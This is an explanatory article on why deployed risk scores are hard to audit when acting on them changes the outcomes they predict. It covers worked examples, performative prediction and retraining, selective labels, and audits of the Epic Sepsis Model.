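# Auditing risk scores after deployment, when acting on the score changes the outcome

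## How acting on a score spoils the test of the score

A risk score is a number, usually from a statistical model, that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. Hospitals score patients on their chance of being readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and schools score pupils on their chance of dropping out. Courts score defendants on their chance of missing a hearing or committing a new crime before trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives in places whose courts use such tools.

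Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and each case that scores above it gets a flag, a label that calls for action. The intervention is the action taken in response, such as treatment, closer monitoring, protection or detention. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) give the example of hospitals that offer extra help after discharge to patients who score above 10 on the LACE index, a simple score for readmission risk.

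Tests of such scores commonly use four measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of all cases with the outcome that the score had flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should have the outcome.

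All of these measures compare a prediction with a later event, and they assume that nobody used the prediction to change the event. A weather forecast meets that assumption because no one can act on it to stop the rain. Hospitals and courts adopt risk scores to change the events the scores predict, which violates the assumption.

### A good score that comes to look bad

In a group of 1,000 people, a score flags 200. If nobody acted on the score, 40% of the flagged people and 5% of the rest would have the event, or 80 events among the flagged and 40 among the other 800. The score's PPV would then be 40%, and its sensitivity would be 80 out of 120, or 67%.

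Now suppose staff act on every flag, and the intervention prevents three quarters of the events among flagged people, leaving 20. The score sorts people as well as it did before, but an auditor working from the records finds a PPV of 20 out of 200, or 10%, and a sensitivity of 20 out of 60, or 33%. Calibration also looks poor, since a predicted risk of 40% now goes with an event rate of 10%.

The better the intervention works, the worse the score looks. Here is the same population with interventions of different strength (the AUROC treats the score as having two levels, flagged or not, and counts a tie as half):

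| Share of flagged people's events prevented | Events left among the flagged | Recorded PPV | Recorded sensitivity | Recorded AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40% | 67% | 0.77 |
| Half | 40 | 20% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Three quarters | 20 | 10% | 33% | 0.57 |
| Seven eighths | 10 | 5% | 20% | 0.50 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

If flagged people would otherwise have events eight times as often as everyone else, an intervention that prevents seven eighths of their events makes the two rates equal, and the score looks no better than chance. If the intervention prevents all of their events, the flag appears to pick out the safest people in the population.

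Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced the same decay with a published hospital model. They searched patient records for patients whom the model had flagged but who had not received the intervention, and relabelled each one as treated with some probability. If a relabelled patient had suffered the bad outcome, they removed that outcome with a second probability, to imitate a treatment that worked. As both probabilities rose towards one, the AUROC fell sharply, although the model had not changed. In a further simulation, after the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%.

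They also derived what an auditor would need in order to undo the damage. In simplified form:

- true PPV = recorded PPV + (events prevented ÷ people flagged)
- true sensitivity = 1 − (events among the unflagged ÷ events there would have been without the score)

With the numbers above, the corrected PPV is 10% + 60/200 = 40%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 40/120 = 67%. Both corrections depend on the 60 prevented events, which hospitals cannot record because they did not happen. The formulas also assume that the score changes care only through its flags. They no longer hold exactly if a doctor sees a score just under the threshold and monitors the patient more closely.

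### A worthless score that comes to look good

Closer watching can instead make a score look better than it is. Suppose a score is useless because the 200 people it flags and the 800 it does not flag offend at the same rate, 20%. The police watch the flagged group more closely and catch 80% of its offenders, but only 40% of the offenders in the other group. Recorded offending is then 16% among the flagged and 8% among the rest, so flagged people seem twice as likely to offend. This is a detection effect, in which recorded events rise because someone is watching more closely, while behavior stays the same.

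The police catch 32 offenders whom the score flagged and 64 whom it did not. The recorded sensitivity is 32 out of 96, or 33%, and the AUROC is 0.57. The good score had the same sensitivity and AUROC when its intervention prevented three quarters of the events. An auditor with only these two numbers could not tell a valuable score with an effective intervention from a useless score with extra surveillance.

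Real records carry this risk wherever an outcome is recorded only if someone notices it. Liu and colleagues point out that evaluators of bail tools often use re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending, although arrests also depend on which crimes people report and how heavily the police patrol an area. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, note that hospital staff may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whom the score had earlier placed at high risk. The readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

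### An outcome that cannot occur

Detention removes the evidence altogether. Liu and colleagues note that a defendant in jail cannot, by definition, fail to appear for trial. Such a defendant also has little opportunity to commit a new crime. Suppose the event in the first example is a missed court date and a judge detains all 200 flagged people. An auditor who counts them as having kept their dates will compute a PPV of zero, and one who leaves them out will have no flagged people to study. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where a decision determines whose outcomes can be observed, and bail is their standard example.

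An auditor can lose evidence about a score because the intervention prevented the event, because closer monitoring changed how many events were recorded, or because the decision made the event impossible, as when a court detains someone. If staff prevented events, the auditor needs to know how well the intervention works. If monitoring changed how many events were recorded, the auditor needs a measure of the event that does not depend on who was monitored. If a court detained people, the auditor needs the outcomes of similar people whom it released.

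One intervention can have several of these effects at once. Supervision by a probation officer may discourage offending and also make offences easier to detect. Suppose it cuts offending in the second example's flagged group from 20% to 10%, while the police still catch 80% of offenders there and 40% elsewhere. The recorded rate would then be 8% in both groups, and an auditor would see neither the drop in offending nor the higher detection rate.

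### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians describe the missing evidence in terms of two potential outcomes for each person: Y(0), what would happen without the intervention, and Y(1), what would happen with it. Only one of the two can be observed, depending on whether staff act. The recorded outcome is Y(0) for people whom staff left alone and Y(1) for people on whom they acted, even though the prediction that prompted the action was about Y(0).

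In the first example, 180 of the 200 flagged people end up without the event. The intervention prevented it in 60 of them, and the other 120 would not have had it even without the intervention. The records don't show who belongs to which group, so an auditor who counts all 180 as false alarms is wrong about a third of them.

Many writers say that treatment "censors" the untreated outcome. The word comes from survival studies, where a patient who leaves early is censored because researchers know only that the event had not happened by that date. It fits loosely here, since a treated patient does have a recorded outcome, but it is the outcome under treatment. Feng and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks. The analogy does hold in one way that matters for an audit, because untreated outcomes are missing more often as the score rises. The people at highest risk are the most likely to get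 the intervention, so those left untreated are not a representative sample of everyone.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, advise doctors to ask for a patient's risk both with and without treatment. If the untreated risk is low, treatment may be unnecessary however well it works, and if the outlook is poor even with treatment, the patient may reasonably decline it.

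Running a model twice, once with the treatment box ticked and once without, can give wrong answers about a patient's risk with and without treatment. One example is PREDICT, a model of five-year heart disease risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, PREDICT gives a risk of 15%. With the medication box unticked, the risk drops to 11%. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which was not among the model's inputs. The 11% describes healthier people who never needed the drugs, so it doesn't estimate this woman's risk if she stopped taking them.

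An auditor also has to define "without the intervention", and the definition changes the results. Ansari and colleagues compare against a hospital that has no score, where doctors still treat some patients on their own judgement. Feng and colleagues instead fix the treatment, such as no follow-up appointment for anyone. For example, the recorded negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who stay free of the event) is correct for the hospital without a score, because nothing has changed for people without a flag. In the first example it is 95% whatever the intervention does. The recorded value is too high if the comparison is no follow-up for anyone, in part because some unflagged patients get an appointment anyway and stay well because of it.

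### From biopsies to deployed models

Doctors faced a related problem long before hospitals had predictive software. They evaluate a diagnostic test by checking it against a definitive examination, but often only patients who test positive have that examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain this with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only above a certain PSA level, so they learn little about cancers below that level. The resulting distortion is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

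In an example from Cronin and Vickers, 500 people have a scan, and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Of those 100 people, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. The Begg and Greenes correction applies the disease rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. That gives an estimated 67 diseased people with abnormal scans (two thirds of 100) and 50 with normal scans (one eighth of 400), so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

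This correction works only if nothing besides the test result influences who gets a biopsy, and even then a few cases can change the result a lot. Had the 40 biopsies in the normal group found one case instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%. Many investigators never made the correction. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011), Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

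A risk score usually predicts an event that has not happened yet, so acting on the score can change the event itself as well as the chance of seeing it. A tumour, by contrast, is there whether or not anyone takes a biopsy. Paxton and colleagues, including Saria, raised this difficulty in 2013 for models trained on electronic medical records. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) explains how the problem starts before deployment. If doctors always treat a certain group of very sick patients in time, those patients never have the bad outcome, and the learning algorithm gives their symptoms a low severity score. If another hospital then relies on the score alone to decide on treatment, staff there may leave the same kind of patient untreated.

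Researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was low enough for doctors to treat them safely at home. The model placed patients with asthma in the low-risk group, likely because hospitals had been giving them intensive care, as van Geloven and colleagues explain. Sending these patients home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) extended the argument to models already in use. They warned that prognostic models "will be victims of their own success" because the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They proposed modelling the outcome and the interventions together. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, agreed about the problem but argued that adding treatments to a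 model is not enough. The builder has to set out to estimate the patient's risk if no one intervenes, which requires the methods of causal inference. The PREDICT example suggests they were right, since that model included the treatment and still gave a misleading answer. Computer scientists have since named the wider phenomenon performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data later used to judge it.

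### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask whether the score correctly predicted what would have happened without action, whether acting on it helped, and whether the score has got worse over time. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

Whether the prediction was right depends only on Y(0). In the first example, the PPV is 40% and the sensitivity is 67%, even if the values calculated from the records change once staff begin to act.

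The benefit of acting is the difference between Y(0) and Y(1), which in the example is 60 events prevented. A score can be accurate without leading to any such benefit. *From algorithms to action* (2024) makes this point about cancer care, where a model can predict accurately in a forward-looking study and still not help in choosing a treatment. Staff may also ignore the score. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers mostly disregarded it.

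A drop in events does not show that the score predicts well, either. A lottery that flagged 200 of the 1,000 people at random would reach about 24 of the 120 future events, and the same intervention would prevent 18 of them, even though the lottery predicted nothing. The case for the score is that acting on it prevents 60 events rather than 18.

Whether the score has got worse over time is the hardest of the three to answer from ordinary records. Scores go stale because patients get older, treatments improve and laboratories change how they measure things, so every prediction model has an implicit expiry date, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) puts it. PPV falls when a score goes stale, but it also falls when a good score leads to treatment that works.

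The usual response to a falling PPV is to refit the model on recent data, but Lenert and colleagues cautioned that this may not be the best response. In the first example, a refitted model would give the 200 flagged people a 10% risk, because 10% of them had the event while staff were intervening. If the threshold for action were 20%, the model would no longer flag any of them, staff would stop intervening, and the 60 events they had been preventing would happen.

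## What theory shows about accuracy measured after deployment

The records of a deployed score contain the untreated outcome, Y(0), only for people whom staff left alone. An auditor can use those people to estimate the untreated risk of everyone else if three conditions hold:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of a person who got no intervention is that person's Y(0).
- No unmeasured confounding (or exchangeability): among people with the same recorded facts, who got the intervention is unrelated to Y(0).
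- Overlap (or positivity): every kind of person had some chance of going without the intervention.

With X for the recorded facts and A = 0 for no intervention, the estimate takes two steps:

P(Y(0) = 1 | X) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0)

The first equality holds because of no unmeasured confounding, and the second because of consistency. Overlap guarantees that some untreated people have those facts and can be counted.

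In the earlier example, the 200 flagged people have an untreated risk of 40%. Suppose staff treat 150 of them. If staff chose the 150 for reasons unrelated to risk, about 20 of the other 50 will have the event, and the auditor will correctly estimate the risk at 40%. If staff treated the people who looked sickest, the remaining 50 might have a risk of only 20%. The auditor would then count 10 events and put the score's PPV at 20%, although the 150 treated people would have had 70 events without treatment. When the doctors' impressions are not in the records, the auditor cannot tell from them which of these happened.

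Consistency can also fail, because a nurse who sees a high score may check on a patient more often without starting the official treatment. The records then list the patient as untreated even though the score changed their care. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that data from people who received a score but no treatment are not enough to retrain a model, so the hospital has to create a holdout group by deliberately giving some people no score.

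### When staff always obey the threshold

If staff act on every flag, nobody above the threshold goes untreated, so overlap fails for flagged patients. A larger sample doesn't help, because even a million flagged patients would include no untreated ones. Without further assumptions, flagged patients' risk without treatment could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the auditor can at best bound the score's accuracy.

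Evidence runs short well before that point. The table assumes that staff skip flags at random, which is the best case for the auditor:

| Share of flags staff act on | Flagged people left untreated (of 200) | Events expected among them | Margin of error on the 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 | about 10 points either way |
| 90% | 20 | 8 | about 21 points either way |
| 99% | 2 | about 1 | too wide to use |
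| 100% | 0 | none | no estimate |

The more staff trust a score, the less anyone can learn about it from its own records, because fewer of the patients it flags go untreated. The patients who still go untreated are also likely to be less typical, such as those who refused treatment or were too frail for it, which makes unmeasured confounding worse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the limiting case, in which a hospital gives everyone a score and nobody can observe the risk people would have had without it.

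Statistical correction does not solve this problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated a lender that learned about repayment only from the applicants it accepted. One method they tried was a doubly robust estimator, a standard correction that combines a model of the outcome with a model of whose outcomes are observed. It diverged, and they suggest that threshold decisions may violate its assumptions.

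Overlap also fails when everyone in the data got the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

### Harm that makes a prediction come true

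In the earlier example, a useful score looked worse once staff acted on it. Conversely, a harmful score can look accurate, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows with an imagined cancer centre. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms and prolong life a little. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

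In an illustrative version of this example, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy cuts six-month deaths from 80 to 60 in the fast-growing group, but in the slow-growing group 40 die with or without it.

| | Deaths among the 100 flagged | Deaths among the 100 others | PPV | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
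| After the score, flagged patients untreated | 80 | 40 | 80% | 67% | 0.71 |

All three measures improve even though twenty more people die, because each extra death is in the group the model had marked as likely to die and so counts as a correct prediction.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues then work out when this happens in general. They assume that patients fall into two groups, that before the score doctors treated either everyone or no one, and that nothing else changes. Under those assumptions the score alters the care of only one group. The AUROC rises when the gap between the groups widens, which means either that the group with the better outlook improved or that the group with the worse outlook got worse. An auditor who knows whose care changed can tell which it was:

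| Care before the score | Whom the score selects for treatment | Whose care changes | A rising AUROC means | A falling AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | High-risk patients | High-risk patients gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
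| No one treated | Low-risk patients | Low-risk patients gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |

In the example of the 200 flagged people, the AUROC fell because the intervention worked, so that example belongs in the first row. The cancer centre belongs in the third row.

The third row is the most worrying in practice. If a treatment helps both groups and doctors use a score to withhold it from patients with a poor outlook, the AUROC is certain to rise and those patients are certain to do worse. Doctors may use scores this way to ration ventilators in a pandemic, and the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Harm with a rising AUROC is less likely in the first row, because the treatment would have to hurt the high-risk patients, and most treatments reach the market only after trials have shown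 a benefit on average.

Testing the model on old data doesn't protect against harm, because the result doesn't depend on how well the model discriminated before deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues repeated the calculation for a range of moderate treatment effects, and in some of the harmful cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

The assumptions are strict, though. Most hospitals treat some patients and not others before they use any score, and their mix of patients changes over time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using their table to look for past harm from models deployed without proper testing, but do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

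### Calibrated before and after

In the cancer example, a calibration check would have revealed the problem, although the AUROC did not. The model predicted that 60% of the flagged patients would die, and 80% did.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a stronger result. Suppose a score is calibrated on the old data, so that its prediction for each group equals the event rate under the old care. Suppose it is also calibrated after deployment, so that the same prediction equals the event rate under the new care. The two event rates must then be equal. The difference between them is

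(change in the share of the group that gets treatment) × (effect of treatment on the group's event rate)

and a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So in every group, either treatment did not change or it changed where it makes no difference to the outcome. In the cancer example the change in treatment is −1 and the effect of treatment on deaths is −20 points, which gives the 20 extra deaths per 100.

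A score that stays calibrated after deployment has therefore not changed the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a score useless for decisions, which is slightly too strong. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and those patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes that everyone with the same predicted risk belongs to a single group. If a score assigns a 40% risk to many different kinds of people, the intervention could save ten of them and kill ten others, and the score would still look perfectly calibrated.

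### Judging by effect or by accuracy

Given these results, auditors cannot test a deployed score by taking its AUROC or calibration at face value. Researchers disagree about what should replace these measures.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues want evaluators to measure how using the score affects patients. They think the best experiment is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give some randomly chosen caregivers access to the score and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They consider a before-and-after comparison weaker, because other policies may have changed when the score was launched. They also object that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focuses on monitoring predictive performance, which would miss a case like the cancer centre.

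Van Geloven and colleagues focus on making the prediction itself correct by asking developers to specify the treatment conditions under which it holds, for example the patient's risk if he or she does not start the drug. One of their examples is QRISK3, which British family doctors use to decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for people in the data who began taking statins during the ten years of follow-up. A person may have a low score because similar people started treatment later, so the score doesn't give that person's risk without statins.

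Four researchers signed both papers, but the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a score correctly identifies 100 patients whose untreated risk is 50%, but the available drug does nothing for them. In another 100 patients, whose untreated risk is 30%, the same drug would prevent two thirds of the events. The score passes a test of accuracy, yet acting on it prevents no events, while treating the second group would prevent 20.

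A trial of the effect tests the score, the staff and the treatment together, so if it finds no benefit, it cannot by itself show which part failed. Even if it finds a benefit, the score may still be poor, since the random lottery described earlier also prevented some events. The result becomes less reliable whenever the treatment changes.

To decide whether to keep using a score, a hospital needs to know how the score affects patients' outcomes. Setting the threshold, or moving the score to a hospital with different treatments, requires knowing patients' risk without treatment. To estimate either one, some patients have to go without the score or the treatment, or the auditor has to assume that the records contain every reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

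### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining makes the untreated risk still more important, since the new model learns from outcomes that the old model helped to produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this process its standard mathematical form. They write θ for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Repeated risk minimisation is their name for ordinary retraining. At each round, the developer deploys the current model θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ) and picks the parameters that minimise the average error, or loss, on those data:

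θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model, because it is already the best fit to the data that its own use creates. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data can shift when the parameters shift by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward, and when it is larger, the best-fitting model moves less as the data shift. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

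Suppose a model gives everyone in a group the same risk score. The group's untreated risk is 40%, and staff work harder when the predicted risk is higher, so the recorded risk is 40% minus *k* times the prediction. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ and the sensitivity is *k*, so the condition for convergence is *k* < 1. If *k* is 0.5, successive models predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%. If *k* is 1, they alternate between 40% and 0% indefinitely.

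The stable model in the first case would pass a calibration check every year, because 26.7% of the group does have the event. The untreated risk is still 40%, so the rate would rise by half if someone took the prediction as a reason to stop the intervention.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem needs all of its assumptions. For each one, they construct a case in which retraining never settles without it. Thresholds commonly break these assumptions. Valdrighi and colleagues note that the jump at a threshold can violate the sensitivity condition, since a tiny change in the model can switch treatment on or off. In the example of the 200 flagged people, staff stop intervening after one refit, the next refit puts the group's risk at 40% again, and staff resume. The 60 preventable events therefore happen in every other period.

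*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that most earlier work relied on the sensitivity condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops that condition and gives a stability result for any convex loss, however abruptly the data respond. This changes little for an auditor, because a stable model fits the outcomes its own use produces, not the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment.

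A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss once its influence on the data is taken into account. In one of their examples, a prediction about a biased coin pushes the coin towards the predicted side. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time before anyone predicts, and the push is a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model's odds are wrong, but its loss is lower because its exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict. Minimising prediction error can thus favour a model that pushes people towards the outcome it forecasts, as happened at the cancer centre.

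Liley and colleagues reach similar conclusions about what they call naive updating, in which each new score replaces the last and is trained only on the latest outcomes. They prove that successive scores may converge to a point where they "predict their own effect", or may swing between two values. In their example, a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and the score correctly reflects this. Doctors respond by taking patients off the drug, so a new model that links January's prescriptions to the year's admissions underestimates the drug's danger.

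In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude two-level score missed the true risk by 12 percentage points on average. Logistic regression, a more flexible method, missed by under 6 points when it learned from data without interventions. When it learned from data collected after doctors had acted on the crude score, it missed the original risk by more than 21 points. They add that without a holdout group, a hospital may not notice the decline in accuracy.

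### Retraining on accepted cases alone

Selective labels can badly damage retraining even if the model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Applied to lending, nine in ten applicants are of a common type, one in ten is of a rare type, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one setting, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. At 0, the model gives both types a 50% chance of repaying. Raising the setting raises the prediction for the rare type and lowers it equally for the common type. Since most applicants are of the common type, the best setting on complete data is 0.

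The lender accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%. If the setting is even slightly above 0, only the rare type gets loans. They all repay, and the lender retrains on them alone. The maximum setting fits those data best, so one round of retraining moves the model as far from the right answer as possible. With a maximum of 5, the model gives the common type less than a 1% chance of repaying, although all of them would. Later data cannot correct the mistake, because the lender never lends to the common type again. A court that detains everyone its score flags and retrains on the defendants it released could also make errors that its later data cannot correct.

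This is a contrived worst case, since even the best model available to the lender is poor, but it shows that retraining on accepted cases has no general guarantee. In the lending simulation, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, models trained only on accepted applicants also ended further from the stable model than models trained with a method that bounded how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

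### A simulation in intensive care

Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged, after a single retraining. HealthDay (2023) reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90%, so the retrained model raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

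This happens because, as Dyagilev and Saria described, successful treatment makes severe illness look less dangerous in the records than it is. The admissions were real but the interventions were simulated, so the percentages depend on how the researchers modelled the doctors' response.

Using one model can also distort the data for another. A new mortality model lost 8 to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury, since preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28%. An auditor of the mortality model could therefore find a decline caused by the kidney injury model. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction has affected.

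## Audits from ordinary records: sepsis, partner violence and heart disease

The most common audit of a deployed score uses existing records and needs no experiment. The auditor compares old scores with what later happened to each person and computes the AUROC, PPV, sensitivity or calibration. If the result is poor, the people who run the score can argue that it looks wrong only because the intervention prevented the predicted outcomes. A critic can discount a good result by arguing that the score merely repeated what staff already knew. Audits of a sepsis alarm, a police risk score and a heart disease calculator show how far auditors can test these arguments with ordinary records.

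### Sepsis: a score that learns from doctors' orders

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment reduces deaths. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records software company Epic Systems, is meant to flag patients before sepsis sets in. It gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of US hospitals use it. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, sends an alert when the score reaches 6.

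Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared Epic's sepsis scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The score reached 6 in 6,971 stays but stayed below 6 for 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. At that threshold, the sensitivity was 33% and the PPV was about 12%.

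To estimate what the model could have added to ordinary care, the study also counted the flagged patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. There were only 183, or about one for every 38 stays above the threshold.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes alone. The timing matters because prediction is easier if the model can use data from after doctors have begun treatment.

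Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much easier. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score within a window of time, and then they moved the end of the window:

| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
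| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until then or the first order suggesting sepsis, whichever came first | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Kamran and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test for poor oxygen supply) as the sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

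The performance in the last row is what random flagging would achieve. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so flagging patients at random would give a PPV of about 5%. A PPV of 5% and a sensitivity of 20% also imply that the model flagged about a fifth of all patients to catch a fifth of the cases.

This problem is usually called label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the model's inputs. The Epic model's inputs include antibiotic orders, so the score rises when a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics. If the patient meets the sepsis criteria some hours later, an auditor counts the high score as a correct early prediction. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) compares this to copying from the doctors.

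The model depended most on doctors' orders for diagnostic tests. Its AUROC was 0.49 before the first order for a blood culture or lactate measurement, and 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids.

Leakage explains only part of the fall, because records also contain less of everything early in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when doctors placed the first order suggesting they suspected sepsis, and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Subtracting gives a rough estimate that 0.09 of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 came from having earlier and thinner data, and 0.06 from relying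 on doctors' orders.

Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUROC. If the window ends when the patient meets the sepsis criteria, patients who never meet them are scored until discharge, typically for 86 hours. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, so they had far fewer chances to reach a high score.

Treatment affects the outcome as well as the inputs. Both Michigan studies based part of their definition of sepsis on the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which count a blood culture and several days of antibiotics as evidence of infection. Who counts as having sepsis therefore depends partly on a doctor's suspicion. Early antibiotics can also stop an infection before any organ fails. The patient then never meets the criteria, and a correct early warning appears in the records as a false alarm. Ignoring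 late scores does not fix this, so even the figure of 0.47 does not measure how well the model predicts what would happen without treatment.

The model could look poor because its alerts were preventing sepsis, and the Michigan data allow a partial check of this. According to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study left out the stays in which staff could have received alerts and found an AUROC of 0.63. Their own study kept those stays and found 0.62 for the same window. If the alerts had prevented much sepsis, the second figure should have been clearly lower. They also cite a study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics. These comparisons do not measure how much sepsis doctors prevented on their own initiative.

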